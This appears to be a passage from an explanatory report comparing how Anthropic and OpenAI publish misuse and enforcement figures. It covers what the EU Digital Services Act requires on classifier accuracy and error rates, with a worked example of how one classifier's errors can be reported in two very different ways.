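Anthropic's transparency page gives no error rate or interval, and it omits the number of accounts staff reviewed, so nobody outside the company can calculate the misuse rate among them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts government data requests and child-safety reports, including 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children from January to June 2026. Counts like these measure how much enforcement takes place but not how accurate it is. Google, Microsoft or Meta, which also run large AI services, may publish something closer to a misuse rate.

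EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports an estimate from the company's filing for its stock market listing. Customers that Anthropic had found breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. This is a share of revenue, not of accounts, so one large customer can outweigh thousands of small ones. It also covers only the customers Anthropic identified, and the range is not a confidence interval for misuse among those it reviewed.

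The EU's Digital Services Act requires more. Articles 15(1) and 24(1), which OpenAI cites in the cover letter for its 2025 report, require online platforms to publish regular reports on content moderation, including their use of automated tools. Under Article 15, these reports must include indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible error rate. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must report at least every six months and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. Schumacher (2026) reports in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* that ChatGPT passed this threshold and came under the stricter rules in August 2026.

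Anthropic's first report under the Act covers May to December 2025 and only the parts of Claude.ai to which the Act applies. The overview describes the detection systems but gives no error rate, and the figures are in separate templates. Anthropic says the format does not always suit a service like Claude.ai.

The Act does not define the rate of error or require a margin of uncertainty, which gives providers wide latitude in what they report. In the running example, a classifier with a threshold of 0.55 flags 70 harmless accounts and misses 70 harmful ones. The provider could report an error rate of 0.14%, since the classifier made 140 mistakes in 100,000 decisions. It could also report that 35% of the flagged accounts were harmless.
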